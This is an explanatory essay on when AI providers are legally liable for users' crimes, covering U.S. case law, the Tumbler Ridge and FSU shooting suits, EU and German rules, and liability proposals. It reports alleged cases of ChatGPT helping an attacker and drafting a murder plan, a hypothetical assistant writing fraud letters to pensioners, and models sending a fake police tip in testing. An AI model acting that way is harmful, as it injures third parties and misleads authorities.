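Aiding and abetting might seem a better fit for an obedient assistant, and it can cover purely financial losses like the pensioners'. A leading American case, *Halberstam v. Welch* (1983), involved clerical help. Linda Hamilton lived with a burglar, Bernard Welch, who killed a man during a break-in. She hadn't taken part in the burglary or known about the killing in advance. But she had typed letters and kept records for his sales of stolen goods, and an appeal court held that she had to compensate the dead man's family.

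An assistant that writes to pensioners and tracks their replies does work similar to Hamilton's. But Hamilton knew, at least in general terms, that Welch was doing something criminal, while in the pensioner fraud nobody at the provider may have seen the conversation. If a human employee had written the messages, a court could often treat her knowledge as the company's. An AI system isn't a legal person, so it is unclear whether its provider "knows" what a user has told the assistant.

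Three recent Supreme Court decisions make it hard to hold a company liable just because it knew that some of its customers were criminals.

- ***Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023).** The family of a man killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Facebook and Google for letting the group use their services. The Court rejected the claim unanimously. The companies' services were open to everyone, and their algorithms treated the group's posts like any others. The claim rested, in a phrase that Tone quotes, "less on affirmative misconduct and more on passive nonfeasance."
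- ***Smith & Wesson v. Mexico* (2025).** Mexico accused American gun manufacturers of continuing to supply dealers who they knew were selling to traffickers. The Court, again unanimous, held that being indifferent to a crime isn't the same as helping it. Mexico hadn't identified particular illegal sales that the manufacturers had assisted.
- ***Cox v. Sony* (2026).** Record companies had won $1 billion from a jury because Cox, an internet provider, kept serving customers whom they had repeatedly accused of piracy. The Court ruled for Cox. It held that a company is responsible for its customers' copyright infringement only if it meant them to infringe, which a plaintiff can show by proving that it encouraged them or that its service was tailored to infringement.

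These decisions protect a provider that knows only that about ten of its 100 customers are wrongdoers. *Cox* may even protect a provider that has received complaints about a particular customer, at least in copyright cases. Few providers encourage crime, and a general-purpose assistant isn't tailored to it.

Still, all three defendants were further from the wrongdoing than an AI provider often is. Twitter didn't write the Islamic State's posts, and Smith & Wesson didn't choose anyone's target, but an assistant that obeys a fraudster writes the message to a particular pensioner and then answers the pensioner's questions. In *Taamneh*, the Court also left open whether a company could be liable for supplying something unusually dangerous. None of the three decisions binds a state court applying its own state's tort law, though state judges often find the Supreme Court's reasoning persuasive.

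### Does Section 230 protect providers?

Section 230, part of a 1996 law, protects websites from liability for their users' posts. It applies to information provided by somebody else. Anyone responsible even "in part" for creating information counts as its provider, and a chatbot's maker seems at least partly responsible for what the chatbot writes. At a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that text composed by an AI goes beyond what Section 230 protects. His remark was not a ruling, and appeals courts have yet to settle the matter.

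Sometimes the user supplies the harmful part himself. If a fraudster pastes in a finished scam letter and the assistant only sends it, the provider looks more like an email company. If he asks the assistant to translate the letter or fix its grammar, the case falls somewhere between sending the letter and writing it. In cases about websites, the federal appeals court that covers California has asked whether the company materially contributed to what made the content illegal. Correcting a fraudster's spelling might not count, but inventing the scam's story, such as a thief emptying the victim's account, probably would.

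Section 230 also seems to be a weak defense against a claim that a company should have warned somebody. In 2016 the same court let a woman sue a company that owned a modelling website and allegedly knew two men were using it to find women to rape. She claimed only that the company should have told her what it knew, not that it should have removed anything its users had posted.

### Is a chatbot's answer free speech?

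OpenAI's lawyers argue that the First Amendment protects conversations with chatbots as it protects books and video games (McIntyre, 2026, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*). Tone, of the free-speech group FIRE, sets out the case law behind such arguments. Two mushroom hunters needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopedia that wrongly described a species as edible. They sued the publisher and lost because the court held that the ideas in a book aren't a product and that the publisher had no duty to check them. Courts have rejected similar claims over suicides that families blamed on the game Dungeons & Dragons and on a Netflix drama.

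The courts in these cases feared that publishers who might have to pay for their readers' injuries would avoid useful subjects. Tone thinks the danger is greater with AI, because a newspaper can read each sentence before printing it and an AI provider can't. The provider would have to use cruder methods, such as refusing to discuss whole topics. Hamdani's honest customers would then lose information they had a constitutional right to receive.

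In most of these cases, though, the injured person was the reader or player. Courts have been less protective when words helped one person kill another. They allowed a negligence claim against a magazine that ran a "gun for hire" advertisement, and an aiding-and-abetting claim against the publisher of a manual for contract killers. Tone accepts that the First Amendment doesn't protect someone who hears a stranger's plan to rob a particular bank and coaches him through it. But the manual's publisher had conceded, for the purposes of the case, that it meant criminals to use the book, a concession no AI provider is likely to make.

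So a provider should be fairly safe if its assistant explains how persuasive emails work, and less safe if the assistant writes fraudulent ones to two thousand named people. The free-speech argument also seems weak against a claim that the company should have called the police, since calling them wouldn't require the company to change anything its chatbot writes.

### The Tumbler Ridge lawsuits

The largest test of these doctrines is in a federal court in California, which by November 2026 had 41 suits before it over the Tumbler Ridge shooting. Survivors, victims' families, the local school district and the government of British Columbia brought the suits. The table separates what OpenAI accepts from what the plaintiffs have yet to prove. It draws on McIntyre, Claims Journal's *OpenAI Faces New Lawsuits Linked to Shooting at Canadian School* (2026) and The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders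 release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026).

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| OpenAI closed the attacker's account in June 2025 without telling the police, and she opened another | OpenAI accepts this |
| Its software had flagged the account for planning an attack | Alleged |
| Two employees thought she was a credible threat and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities | Alleged |
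| Company leaders overruled them to protect OpenAI's reputation | Alleged. OpenAI says the threat didn't meet its threshold, and denies that its chief global affairs officer took part in the decision |
| ChatGPT later gave her advice on improving a device for her ammunition | Reported by a magazine, partly from unnamed sources |
| A call to the police would have prevented the attack | Unproven |

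Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting* reports that the province makes the same central allegation, that OpenAI's leaders rejected their staff's recommendation to notify the police. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has publicly apologised to the town for not alerting the police, but the apology isn't an admission that the company had a legal duty to do so.

OpenAI first tried to move the cases to Canada. It argued that the shooting raises questions about British Columbia's policing, mental-health treatment, gun laws and schools (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). Many witnesses are also in British Columbia, beyond the reach of a Californian court's orders (MLex, 2026, *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada*). The individual plaintiffs reply that nearly everyone who reviewed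 the account worked in California. They also say that British Columbia's rules on wrongful death could let some families recover little more than funeral costs.

Both sides have a point, because the case concerns a decision made in California and what the Canadian police would have done with a warning. But OpenAI's appeal to British Columbia's interests became less persuasive when the province chose to sue in California. Its premier, David Eby, blames OpenAI for the growing number of suits and says the company walked away from mediation (The Canadian Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026).

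In October one plaintiff, Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the school, asked the court to apply *Tarasoff*, arguing that ChatGPT had acted like a therapist for some users, including the attacker. On 18 November OpenAI moved to dismiss all the suits, replying correctly that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist. That would answer Stacey's argument if the duty applied only to people with a licence, but the court in *Tarasoff* based the duty on the therapist's relationship with a dangerous person and knowledge of the danger. A judge could decide that a company whose staff had read the conversations was in a similar position. Lior calls the case relatively straightforward for that reason.

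As far as has been reported, the attacker did not name a victim in the flagged conversations, which makes the comparison with *Tarasoff* harder. A judge could also decide that the ban ended OpenAI's relationship with her, at least until she came back with a second account.

The 30 suits filed in September allege more than a failure to warn. Harrison Dupré reports that they accuse OpenAI of giving the attacker "substantial assistance and encouragement". This is the language of aiding and abetting, and the accusation depends heavily on what ChatGPT wrote to her.

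On 3 December Judge Corley refused OpenAI's request to keep the chat logs sealed and ordered their release on 8 December, apart from passages about making weapons and explosives. She wrote that one central issue is how ChatGPT responded to someone who identified herself as a minor with mental-health problems. She also found that OpenAI hadn't shown that a federal law on the privacy of electronic communications applies to ChatGPT. The Canadian Press reports no decision on whether OpenAI is liable, and by 5 December no ruling had been reported on OpenAI's motions to dismiss the cases or send them to Canada.

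### Florida State University and North Carolina

Plaintiffs are also suing OpenAI over a mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. One woman's suit claims ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, OpenAI has asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss her suit. OpenAI says it couldn't have known what he planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the shooting.

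That defence is harder to use over Tumbler Ridge, where staff had already read alarming conversations. The Florida plaintiffs may therefore have to rely more on what ChatGPT told the gunman, which raises the First Amendment. A woman whose husband died in the attack argues that it does not protect OpenAI's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. *Survivor of FSU shooting files lawsuit against Open AI* (Cross, 2026) reports that a survivor, Reese Gourley, has also sued. The court does not seem to have ruled on OpenAI's motion yet.

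Florida has its own suit against OpenAI and Altman under consumer-protection law. In September a federal judge sent it back to state court (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). That ruling decided only which court will hear the case.

A suit over a murder plot in North Carolina comes closer to the picture of an obedient assistant. According to Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot*, the complaint alleges that ChatGPT fed a woman's delusions that her husband was abusive and would leave her with nothing in a divorce, then drew up a "personalized plan" for killing him and getting away with it. If the plaintiff can prove this, OpenAI couldn't easily describe its role as a mere failure to act, and a plan for killing one particular man is very different from the general information in an encyclopedia. But the plaintiff would probably still have to show that OpenAI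 was careless and, for aiding and abetting, that it knowingly helped. It also matters whether ChatGPT created the delusions or only went along with them, because an assistant that talks its user into a crime isn't simply obeying her.

### Europe's new product rules

The European Union has partly settled this question by legislation, while American courts are still arguing about it. The EU's new Product Liability Directive counts software, including AI systems, as a product, whether it runs on the customer's device or on the provider's servers. It excludes free and open-source software that developers supply outside a commercial activity. The directive covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, so no court has applied it yet.

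An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it isn't as safe as people are entitled to expect. Courts can order the company to disclose evidence. If the technology makes a defect or causal link excessively difficult to prove, courts can presume it once the claimant shows that it is likely.

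The directive also keeps the manufacturer liable to the victim for all of the damage when a defect and someone else's act cause it together, for example when a hacker gets in through a security flaw. The manufacturer may be able to recover money from the hacker.

This helps only if the product was defective, and an assistant that does what its user asks may not be. The directive requires courts to consider how people will foreseeably use a product, including some misuse, but this is meant to cover people like a tired machine operator or a curious child rather than a deliberate criminal. A victim could argue that the public is now entitled to expect an assistant to refuse to plan a murder, but it would be harder to argue that it should recognize when a polite bank notice is meant for fraud.

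The pensioners couldn't use the directive anyway, because it covers death, injury, property damage and loss of personal data, but not purely financial losses. Europe may also have its own version of the mushroom problem. In 2021 the EU's highest court ruled that an Austrian newspaper wasn't a defective product even though it had wrongly told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. The new directive likewise excludes information, such as the content of an e-book. Courts will have to decide whether a chatbot's answer counts as information or as the functioning of software.

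In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, which would have helped people suing for negligence. It would have let courts presume, in some cases, that a company's fault caused what its AI system produced. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would drop the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and withdrew it later that year. Negligence claims therefore still depend on the law of each member state.

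### Could a provider's managers go to prison?

Managers at AI providers could face criminal charges in Germany. Mojica-Hanke, Goger and colleagues (2026), in *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers*, asked two public prosecutors and two legal scholars who could be guilty when a user makes sexual images of children with an AI model. The two groups analyzed the same hypothetical cases separately, then resolved their differences. Their conclusions are expert opinion, and a German court might disagree.

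They agreed that the main offender is the user. German law doesn't hold companies criminally liable, but it could punish the individual who is legally responsible for the model for aiding and abetting. The offence requires intent, so carelessness isn't enough. But it can be enough to recognise the risk that someone will make such images and consciously accept it, even without wanting it to happen. This test seems easier to meet than the one in *Smith & Wesson*, where indifference didn't count as help.

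The provider's safeguards are therefore important evidence. If it uses the best available moderation and this reduces the risk to a tolerable level, a charge of aiding and abetting is unlikely to succeed. If it has no moderation or outdated moderation, prosecutors could argue that the person in charge accepted the harm that would follow. A ban in the terms of use gives no protection by itself, and may even help the prosecution by showing that the provider foresaw the danger. The consumer terms that make users solely responsible for outputs could hurt providers more than they help.

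The safeguards in an open-weight model have to be up to date when somebody downloads it, since the developer can't change that copy afterwards. A provider that runs the model on its own servers has to keep the safeguards up to date for every request. Such a provider is also more likely to learn about abuse, which can create duties to act. Even so, Mojica-Hanke and colleagues advise developers to host their models, because they can then remove illegal material, improve the filters or shut the service down.

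If another company has modified the model, that company is more likely to be the defendant than the original provider, because it is closer to the user. Moving abroad may not protect either company. German prosecutors can pursue crimes involving sexual images of children even when the crimes happen in another country and nobody involved is German.

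## What form could the liability take?

Legislators who want providers to pay for their users' crimes have to decide when a provider is liable, for which harms, and for how much. American lawmakers and campaigners have proposed several combinations, but none seems to have become law by early December 2026.

The Trump administration would rather rely on lawsuits under existing law than on new rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that creators should be "liable for what they build and generate", as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*. But Eastland (2026) writes in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that it is unsettled whether the developer or the user would pay.

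Much of the debate in Congress is about rogue agents, which do harm that nobody asked for. The main American hacking law requires intent, which is hard to attribute to software. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, warns that an agent could do something that would be a crime for a human "and yet no one could be liable under current law". That gap doesn't arise when an assistant follows a user's instructions, because the user has the intent. The pensioners' problem is that the person who is clearly liable can't pay, so a bill written for rogue agents may not help them.

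Any federal bill that hasn't passed by 3 January 2027 will lapse with the current Congress. Democrats won both chambers in November and plan AI bills that may clarify when companies are responsible for harm, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026).

### When is the provider liable?

Suppose the fraudster's two thousand messages cost the pensioners $400,000. They lose the first $100,000 before the provider's software detects anything. The software then flags the account, but nobody reads the flag, and the pensioners lose another $150,000. One victim's daughter works out which assistant the fraudster is using and complains to the provider. The provider takes a week to close the account, and by then the pensioners have lost the last $150,000 and the fraudster has spent all the money.

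The table shows what the provider would owe under three rules, if it has to cover the fraudster's share as well as its own.

| Rule | Provider owes | What the rule rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Liability only after notice | Up to $150,000 | Answering complaints quickly |
| Negligence, if a careful provider would have read the flag at once | $300,000 | Doing what courts consider reasonable |
| Strict liability | $400,000 | Any precaution that costs less than the losses it prevents |

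A notice rule, which works much like the takedown rule in American copyright law, is the cheapest for providers and the easiest to follow. But the pensioners rarely know that an AI wrote the messages, so most frauds would never lead to a complaint. The provider would also have no reason to build the software that flagged the account, and would have a reason to avoid building it if a flag counted as notice. A shop could also use a false complaint to get a rival's account closed, since the provider would lose only a $20 subscription by closing it.

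Under negligence, what the provider owes depends heavily on how quickly the court thinks a careful company would have read the flag. If the court decides on within the hour, the provider owes $300,000. If it decides a week was reasonable, the provider may owe nothing for that period. Several bills take the negligence approach. Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft Trump America AI Act would give developers and deployers a duty of care to prevent foreseeable harm, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026). Fraud is plainly foreseeable, so the parties would argue in court about how much care is enough.

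A narrower bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers liable if they don't put reasonable limits on their models' hacking abilities. Graham (2026) reports in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* that the liability would be criminal as well as civil, and would extend to the companies that operate the agents. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that Hawley's call for new AI rules puts him at odds with much of his party and the White House.

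Ramakrishnan also favours negligence, but would change it in two ways that matter to the pensioners. First, courts would recognise a duty of care covering financial and emotional harm when a model behaves much like a serious human wrongdoer. Second, when a model does something closely resembling a crime or an intentional wrong, the victim could take the case to a jury without further evidence that the developer was careless. An assistant that writes fake bank warnings and answers the replies seems to qualify, though one that writes a single polite notice probably doesn't.

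Strict liability is the basis of the CLAIM Act (Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct), which Representative Lori Trahan released as a discussion draft on 7 October 2026. Stanciuc reports that developers would be responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, adds that the draft would make it easier for third parties to sue, which the pensioners would need. However, Trahan presents the draft as a response to harms "caused by" AI agents, and a provider would argue that the fraudster caused the harm to the pensioners.

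According to AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025), Rhode Island's bill S0358 would let people who weren't using an AI model sue its developer if the model did something that would be negligent or intentional wrongdoing in a human. The developer could be liable even if it had been careful. The court would presume that the AI had whatever state of mind the claim requires, unless the developer showed otherwise.

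That presumption would help the pensioners if nobody at the provider knew about the fraud, because the court would presume that the assistant had the guilty knowledge. The bill might still need clauses on users who deliberately order the harm and on purely financial losses. It was in committee in June 2025 and seems to have gone no further, since *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) notes that no American jurisdiction has enacted strict liability for AI products.

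### Ordinary harms or only catastrophes?

Some proposals cover only disasters. Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a bill that would require developers of the most advanced models to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The bill would also let the government block the release of a model it judged unsafe, though the company could challenge the decision in court. The negotiators had published no text by mid-September (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

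The Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, has written a model bill for states to copy. The *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (Tsalidis, 2026) would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm, on the theory that building frontier models is an ultra-hazardous activity, like blasting with dynamite. The bill's rationale is that no victim or smaller company could absorb or insure losses of that size.

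A provider may be unable to pay for the largest harms its assistant helps cause, which weakens its incentive to prevent them. Suppose a provider is worth $50 billion, and a $400 million precaution would cut the chance of a $200 billion disaster from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent. The precaution saves society $1 billion on average. It saves the provider only $250 million, because the provider can't lose more than it is worth, so the provider skips it. Liability alone therefore works least well for the largest harms. It works better for fraud, where the damages are small enough for a provider to pay as an ordinary cost.

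#### Duties that governments enforce

A government can instead order precautions in advance. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest frontier developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but the law gives victims no right to damages.

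SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The pensioners' $400,000 loss and the eight deaths at Tumbler Ridge are far below those thresholds. A state could have a strict law on AI catastrophes and still leave most victims of AI misuse no better off.

Trahan has also worked on a federal version of this approach, the draft Great American AI Act. Her office's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) explains that large developers would have to publish and follow safety plans, report incidents and submit to outside audits, with penalties and court orders for those that don't comply. Florida's attorney general has a plan for fines and monitors. New York sued gun dealers, and a court-appointed monitor seems to have made them more careful.

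A regulator can act before anyone gets hurt, and it doesn't have to rely on a victim knowing which provider to blame. But it needs staff who understand the technology, and its fines have to be large enough to matter to the provider, since $1 million is a small sum to a company that earns billions.

### Who pays the user's share?

In most lawsuits with several wrongdoers, a jury divides the fault between them in percentages. Suppose the court finds the provider negligent over the $300,000 the pensioners lost after the flag, and the jury puts 80 per cent of the fault on the fraudster and 20 per cent on the provider. Under several liability, each defendant owes only its own share. The provider pays $60,000, but the fraudster pays none of his share, so the pensioners are $240,000 short. Under joint and several liability, they can collect the whole $300,000 from the provider, which may then try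 to recover the fraudster's share from him.

This choice can matter more than the one between negligence and strict liability. Jurors will naturally put most of the blame on a thief, and a provider that expects to pay a fifth of the losses has only a fifth of the incentive to prevent them.

States differ on whether a defendant must also pay another wrongdoer's share of the damages. But under the American Law Institute's rule, defendants who negligently failed to protect someone from the specific risk of an intentional wrong owe the wrongdoer's share as well as their own, whatever the state's general rule. Many judges follow the Institute's summaries of tort law. Without this exception, a careless security firm could escape most of its liability because the burglar is far more at fault. The same reasoning applies to an AI provider that ignores a flag for fraud.

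LawAI, a think tank on law and AI, recommends that Congress adopt joint and several liability for harms involving AI. Future of Life Institute (2026) would apply it among the frontier developers that contributed to a catastrophe and exempt users, deployers and universities.

#### How jurors divide the blame

Nguyen and colleagues tested how people divide fault when an AI system is involved. In an experiment reported in November 2026, 199 Americans recruited online acted as jurors. Each judged two of four invented cases of unintended harm: a fake kidnapping, a weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and deleted data. They divided the fault between the victim, the user, the company that deployed the AI and the AI itself, then divided it again after being told that an AI can't legally be at fault. Finally, they learned how the law would turn their percentages into money, and could revise their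 answers while watching a live calculator.

About 36 per cent of the jurors blamed the AI in at least one case. When they had to reassign that blame, they gave some of it to people other than the company in 71 of 97 answers.

Removing the AI from the parties at fault increases the user's and victim's shares partly through arithmetic, because the AI's share has to be redistributed. One juror first assigned 10 per cent of the fault to the victim, 40 to the company, 35 to the user and 15 to the AI. Without the AI, the juror assigned 12 per cent to the victim, 47 to the company and 41 to the user, roughly the same proportions as before. Another juror started from the same figures but ended with 25 per cent for the victim, 30 for the company and 45 for the user, so the company bore less of the fault because an AI had been involved. After adjusting for the arithmetic, Nguyen and colleagues still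 found that blame moved to the user or victim in 26 of 95 answers.

The experiment found little sign that jurors would invent a little fault for a rich company so that the victim gets paid, as opponents of joint and several liability might worry. Jurors who learned about a rule with a sharp threshold, such as joint and several liability, moved across that threshold in 3.9 per cent of answers, compared with 2.3 per cent in the control group. A combined analysis found a small shift in favour of victims. One juror raised a company's share of the fault from 10 per cent to exactly 51, the point at which it would owe everything, and justified the change by assuming a promise that the case didn't mention.

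Nguyen and colleagues conclude that companies and users who are careless with generative AI should be jointly and severally liable. Their results modestly support this, but the jurors answered alone, whereas real juries deliberate together. All the harms were also unintended, and jurors would presumably assign a deliberate fraudster much more of the blame. Joint liability also doesn't help if jurors find the company was not at fault. In 44 of 52 answers about the fake kidnapping, jurors assigned the company none of the blame, although the researchers had written that case so that the company did nothing to cause the harm.

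#### Contracts

Even if the law holds a provider liable, the provider may use its terms of service to pass the cost on to users. This matters most when the user is a small company whose employee did something illegal, because the provider could recover the whole sum from the company and have no reason to be careful. LawAI suggests limiting such clauses. The AI LEAD Act, a Senate bill that would let people sue developers over defective designs and missing warnings, includes a title on unconscionable limits to liability.

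### Caps, insurance and immunity

Partnoy and Coffee disagreed about how to limit an auditor's liability, and the limits they proposed are a poor fit for AI providers that sell cheap subscriptions. A lawmaker could instead cap what a provider owes for each incident and require it to carry insurance up to the cap. American law takes a similar approach to nuclear power stations. Their operators must buy insurance and, after a serious accident, pay into a shared fund, but their total liability is limited.

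Compulsory insurance ensures there is money to pay victims, even if the provider is small. It can also make providers more careful if insurers charge less to those with good safeguards. To do that, insurers would need data on which safeguards work, and the insurers of American bars mostly lacked such data. Frauds are common enough that insurers could learn from them within a few years, but catastrophes are too rare for anyone to learn much about them this way.

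A safe harbour protects providers that take specified precautions. California's SB 813, as AI Frontiers describes it, would have shielded developers that followed standards set by outside bodies. A provider then knows in advance what it has to do, which it doesn't under ordinary negligence. If a safe harbour had required staff to read every fraud flag within a day, the provider in the example would have known it was taking a risk by waiting.

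Under a safe harbour, as under negligence, a provider that already meets the standard gains little by doing more, even if fraudsters improve. Developers might also choose a lenient certifier, much as Enron was content with a lenient auditor. A safe harbour should therefore probably expire every year or two, and it should not protect a provider that knew about a particular fraud and did nothing.

Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would offer AI developers immunity in exchange for disclosure. According to PYMNTS, it would protect them from claims over errors when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use AI to serve clients, but only if the developers publish key design specifications and a model card (a technical description of the model). The bill wouldn't excuse recklessness or wilful misconduct. It wouldn't apply to the pensioners' case, since the fraudster isn't a professional serving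 a client, but a similar exchange could be offered for misuse.

Other proposals would give immunity and ask for less in return. The Fulcrum describes a federal framework under which developers wouldn't be responsible when a third party misuses their tools. This framework would rule out almost all gatekeeper liability, and it is hard to reconcile with Bessent's view that creators should be liable for what they build.

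### Must providers report dangerous users?

A duty to report a user to the police could stand on its own or form part of a negligence rule. It is different from the duty to report incidents under SB 53, which requires developers to tell the state about problems with their models but not to name anyone.

If the law punishes providers only for failing to report, they will report too much, as American banks did. A sensible duty to report would start only after a trained person had read the conversations and concluded that the user was seriously planning to hurt somebody. It would protect providers that reported in good faith and punish only reckless failures to report. Police could also publish how many reports were useful, so that indiscriminate reporting would look as bad as not reporting at all.

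Even a good reporting rule helps less against fraud than against violence. The fraudster may be in another country, the police get far more fraud reports than they can investigate, and closing his account usually protects the pensioners he is targeting sooner than a report would. A report therefore shouldn't excuse a provider that leaves the account open.

### Are open-weight developers included?

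A law that covered open-weight developers would mostly affect what they do before release, such as how they train and test a model and whether they publish it.

The Future of Life Institute's model bill would make a developer that releases a model's files strictly liable, for five years, for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm from the model or anything built on it. The institute has also drafted a bill that treats frontier models as products and excuses the original developer when somebody else has substantially altered the model. So if a criminal removed a model's safeguards and used it in an attack, the developer might be liable under the first bill but not the second.

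Five years is a long time for software that closed models usually surpass within months. By then, an attacker could probably choose from many better free models, so the old one would make no real difference. A shorter period, or a rule based on what else was available on the day of the attack, would fit the danger better.

If the law excluded open-weight developers, fraudsters would move to their models, and a provider facing large claims could release its own model's weights to escape liability. But including them would have limited effect, because many of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies such as Moonshot, and an American court would struggle to collect damages from them. Strict liability might stop Amazon from releasing Ergo while people could still download Moonshot's Kimi.

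A compromise would be to hold open-weight developers to a duty of care when they release a model. They would have to test it for dangerous abilities and take reasonable steps to remove them, but they would not be liable for fraudulent text that any small model could have written.

### Would liability make providers look away?

Ramakrishnan defends negligence liability, but thinks lawsuits discourage developers from studying and disclosing new risks, and that no change in the liability rules can fully prevent this. This is a serious problem because society depends on developers for most of what it knows about those risks.

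For example, a provider might think there is a one in five chance that its software misses a common kind of fraud, which would cost victims $10 million. Finding out whether it does would cost $100,000. If it does, fixing the software would cost $1 million and prevent $8 million of the harm. Investigating is worthwhile for society because it cuts the expected cost from $2 million to $700,000.

The provider, however, is financially better off not investigating. If it never investigates, victims have little evidence of carelessness and win, say, one time in ten, so it expects to pay $200,000. If it investigates and finds the gap, its own report gives victims their best evidence. Suppose they then win half of their claims over the remaining harm. Including the costs of the study and the repair, the provider expects to pay $500,000.

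Under strict liability, a provider gains nothing from not knowing whether it was careless, because it owes damages either way. But it can still gain from not investigating, because victims have to prove that its assistant was involved. If every victim could prove this, the provider would expect to pay $2 million without the investigation and $700,000 with it. If only one in ten could, it would expect to pay $200,000 without the investigation, and the investigation's records could help the other nine.

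Ramakrishnan proposes giving government bodies or neutral outside experts the power to make sure that developers investigate the risks properly, instead of depending on developers to do it themselves. LawAI recommends a legal duty to test models for unexpected abilities, so that failing to test would itself be a breach. Such a duty would work best for risks that somebody has already thought of, since a court can't easily blame a company for skipping a test that nobody had invented.

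Another remedy is to keep some safety findings out of court. American law already prevents plaintiffs from using a repair made after an accident as proof that the defendant was negligent, partly so that companies aren't afraid to make repairs. Hospitals can share reports on medical errors with safety organisations under a similar protection. A law could protect a provider's studies of misuse in the same way if the provider sent them promptly to a regulator. The victims would lose useful evidence, so the protection should cover only the study, not the underlying facts, such as the flag on the fraudster's account.

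Disclosing a problem can backfire on a company. In October Anthropic disclosed that its models had sent a fake tip to the police during testing. The White House's new Super Intelligence Force responded by publicly warning all developers that it would not tolerate late notification or inadequate fixes. Punishing delay is reasonable, but if the companies that disclose problems attract most of the threats, others may decide to disclose less.

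### Would it slow innovation and hurt small developers?

Ramakrishnan gives one version of the innovation argument, which is mainly an objection to strict liability. A new technology often benefits people who never pay its maker. Suppose a security tool earns its provider $1 million and saves other companies $10 million, while a few hackers use it to do $2 million of damage. Under strict liability, the provider loses money and withdraws the tool, even though it does more good than harm. Under negligence, the provider can keep selling the tool if it takes reasonable precautions against the hackers. The argument is strong for tools with large public benefits but much weaker for the ability to send thousands of messages in a bank's name.

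Small developers have a different complaint, which is that compliance costs them more per user. If reviewing flags properly takes a team that costs $2 million a year, a provider with 100 million users pays two cents per user, while one with 100,000 pays $20. AI Frontiers adds that big laboratories have compliance departments to follow dozens of state laws and small ones don't. It also warns of "accountability theatre", in which companies produce paperwork instead of safety.

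Proposals usually exempt small companies, many by covering only the most advanced models. That makes sense for catastrophes, which probably require such models, but it would send fraudsters to whichever exempt provider had the weakest checks. A better answer is to let small companies share the cost of checks. Many of them build on a large provider's model and could rely on its filters and reviewers if the law made the large provider responsible for that screening. Those that train their own models could buy screening from a specialist, as small shops buy fraud checks for card payments.

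Nguyen and colleagues accept that joint and several liability could slow down small and medium-sized companies, but think the gain in safety is worth it. Neither effect seems to have been measured well. Legal uncertainty is also expensive, particularly for a start-up that one lawsuit could bankrupt, so some small developers might be better off with a clear rule than waiting for judges to work one out.

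A single national law would remove the burden of following fifty different ones, and AI Frontiers calls for Congress to pass one. But the Senate negotiators' draft would override state AI laws. If that came to include ordinary negligence claims, the pensioners would lose most of the law they could sue under, and a duty limited to catastrophes would give them nothing in exchange. Congress could avoid this by leaving the states' common law in place. A draft statute by the policy analyst Dean Ball does so while setting uniform national rules for developers, because Ball thinks differing state rules are especially hard on start-ups and open-source projects.

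## Could law-following assistants replace liability?

Instead of making providers pay, a legislature could require assistants to refuse to break the law, whoever gives the order. This would stop some frauds before anybody had to sue, and it may be the best protection when the wrongdoer is a government. But training doesn't yet make refusals reliable, and when an assistant fails to refuse, the victims get nothing from the provider. Such a requirement therefore seems unlikely to replace liability on its own.

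### What a law-following AI would obey

*Law-Following AI*, by O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (*Fordham Law Review*, 2025), gives the fullest version of the idea. A law-following AI is loyal to its principal, but only within the law. It would book the fraudster's holiday, but it wouldn't write to pensioners posing as their bank, however he phrased the order.

O'Keefe and his co-authors don't ask AI agents to obey every law perfectly. They think the central parts of criminal law, constitutional law and basic tort law matter much more than niche rules, and they are unsure exactly which laws to include. They might also let an agent take some legal risk, as people do when the law is uncertain. Any version of the list would cover fraud.

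Language models can read laws as written, whereas many legal scholars used to think a programmer would have to translate each law into code for a machine to follow it. O'Keefe and colleagues expect future agents to find the relevant statutes, track changes in the law and consult human lawyers in hard cases.

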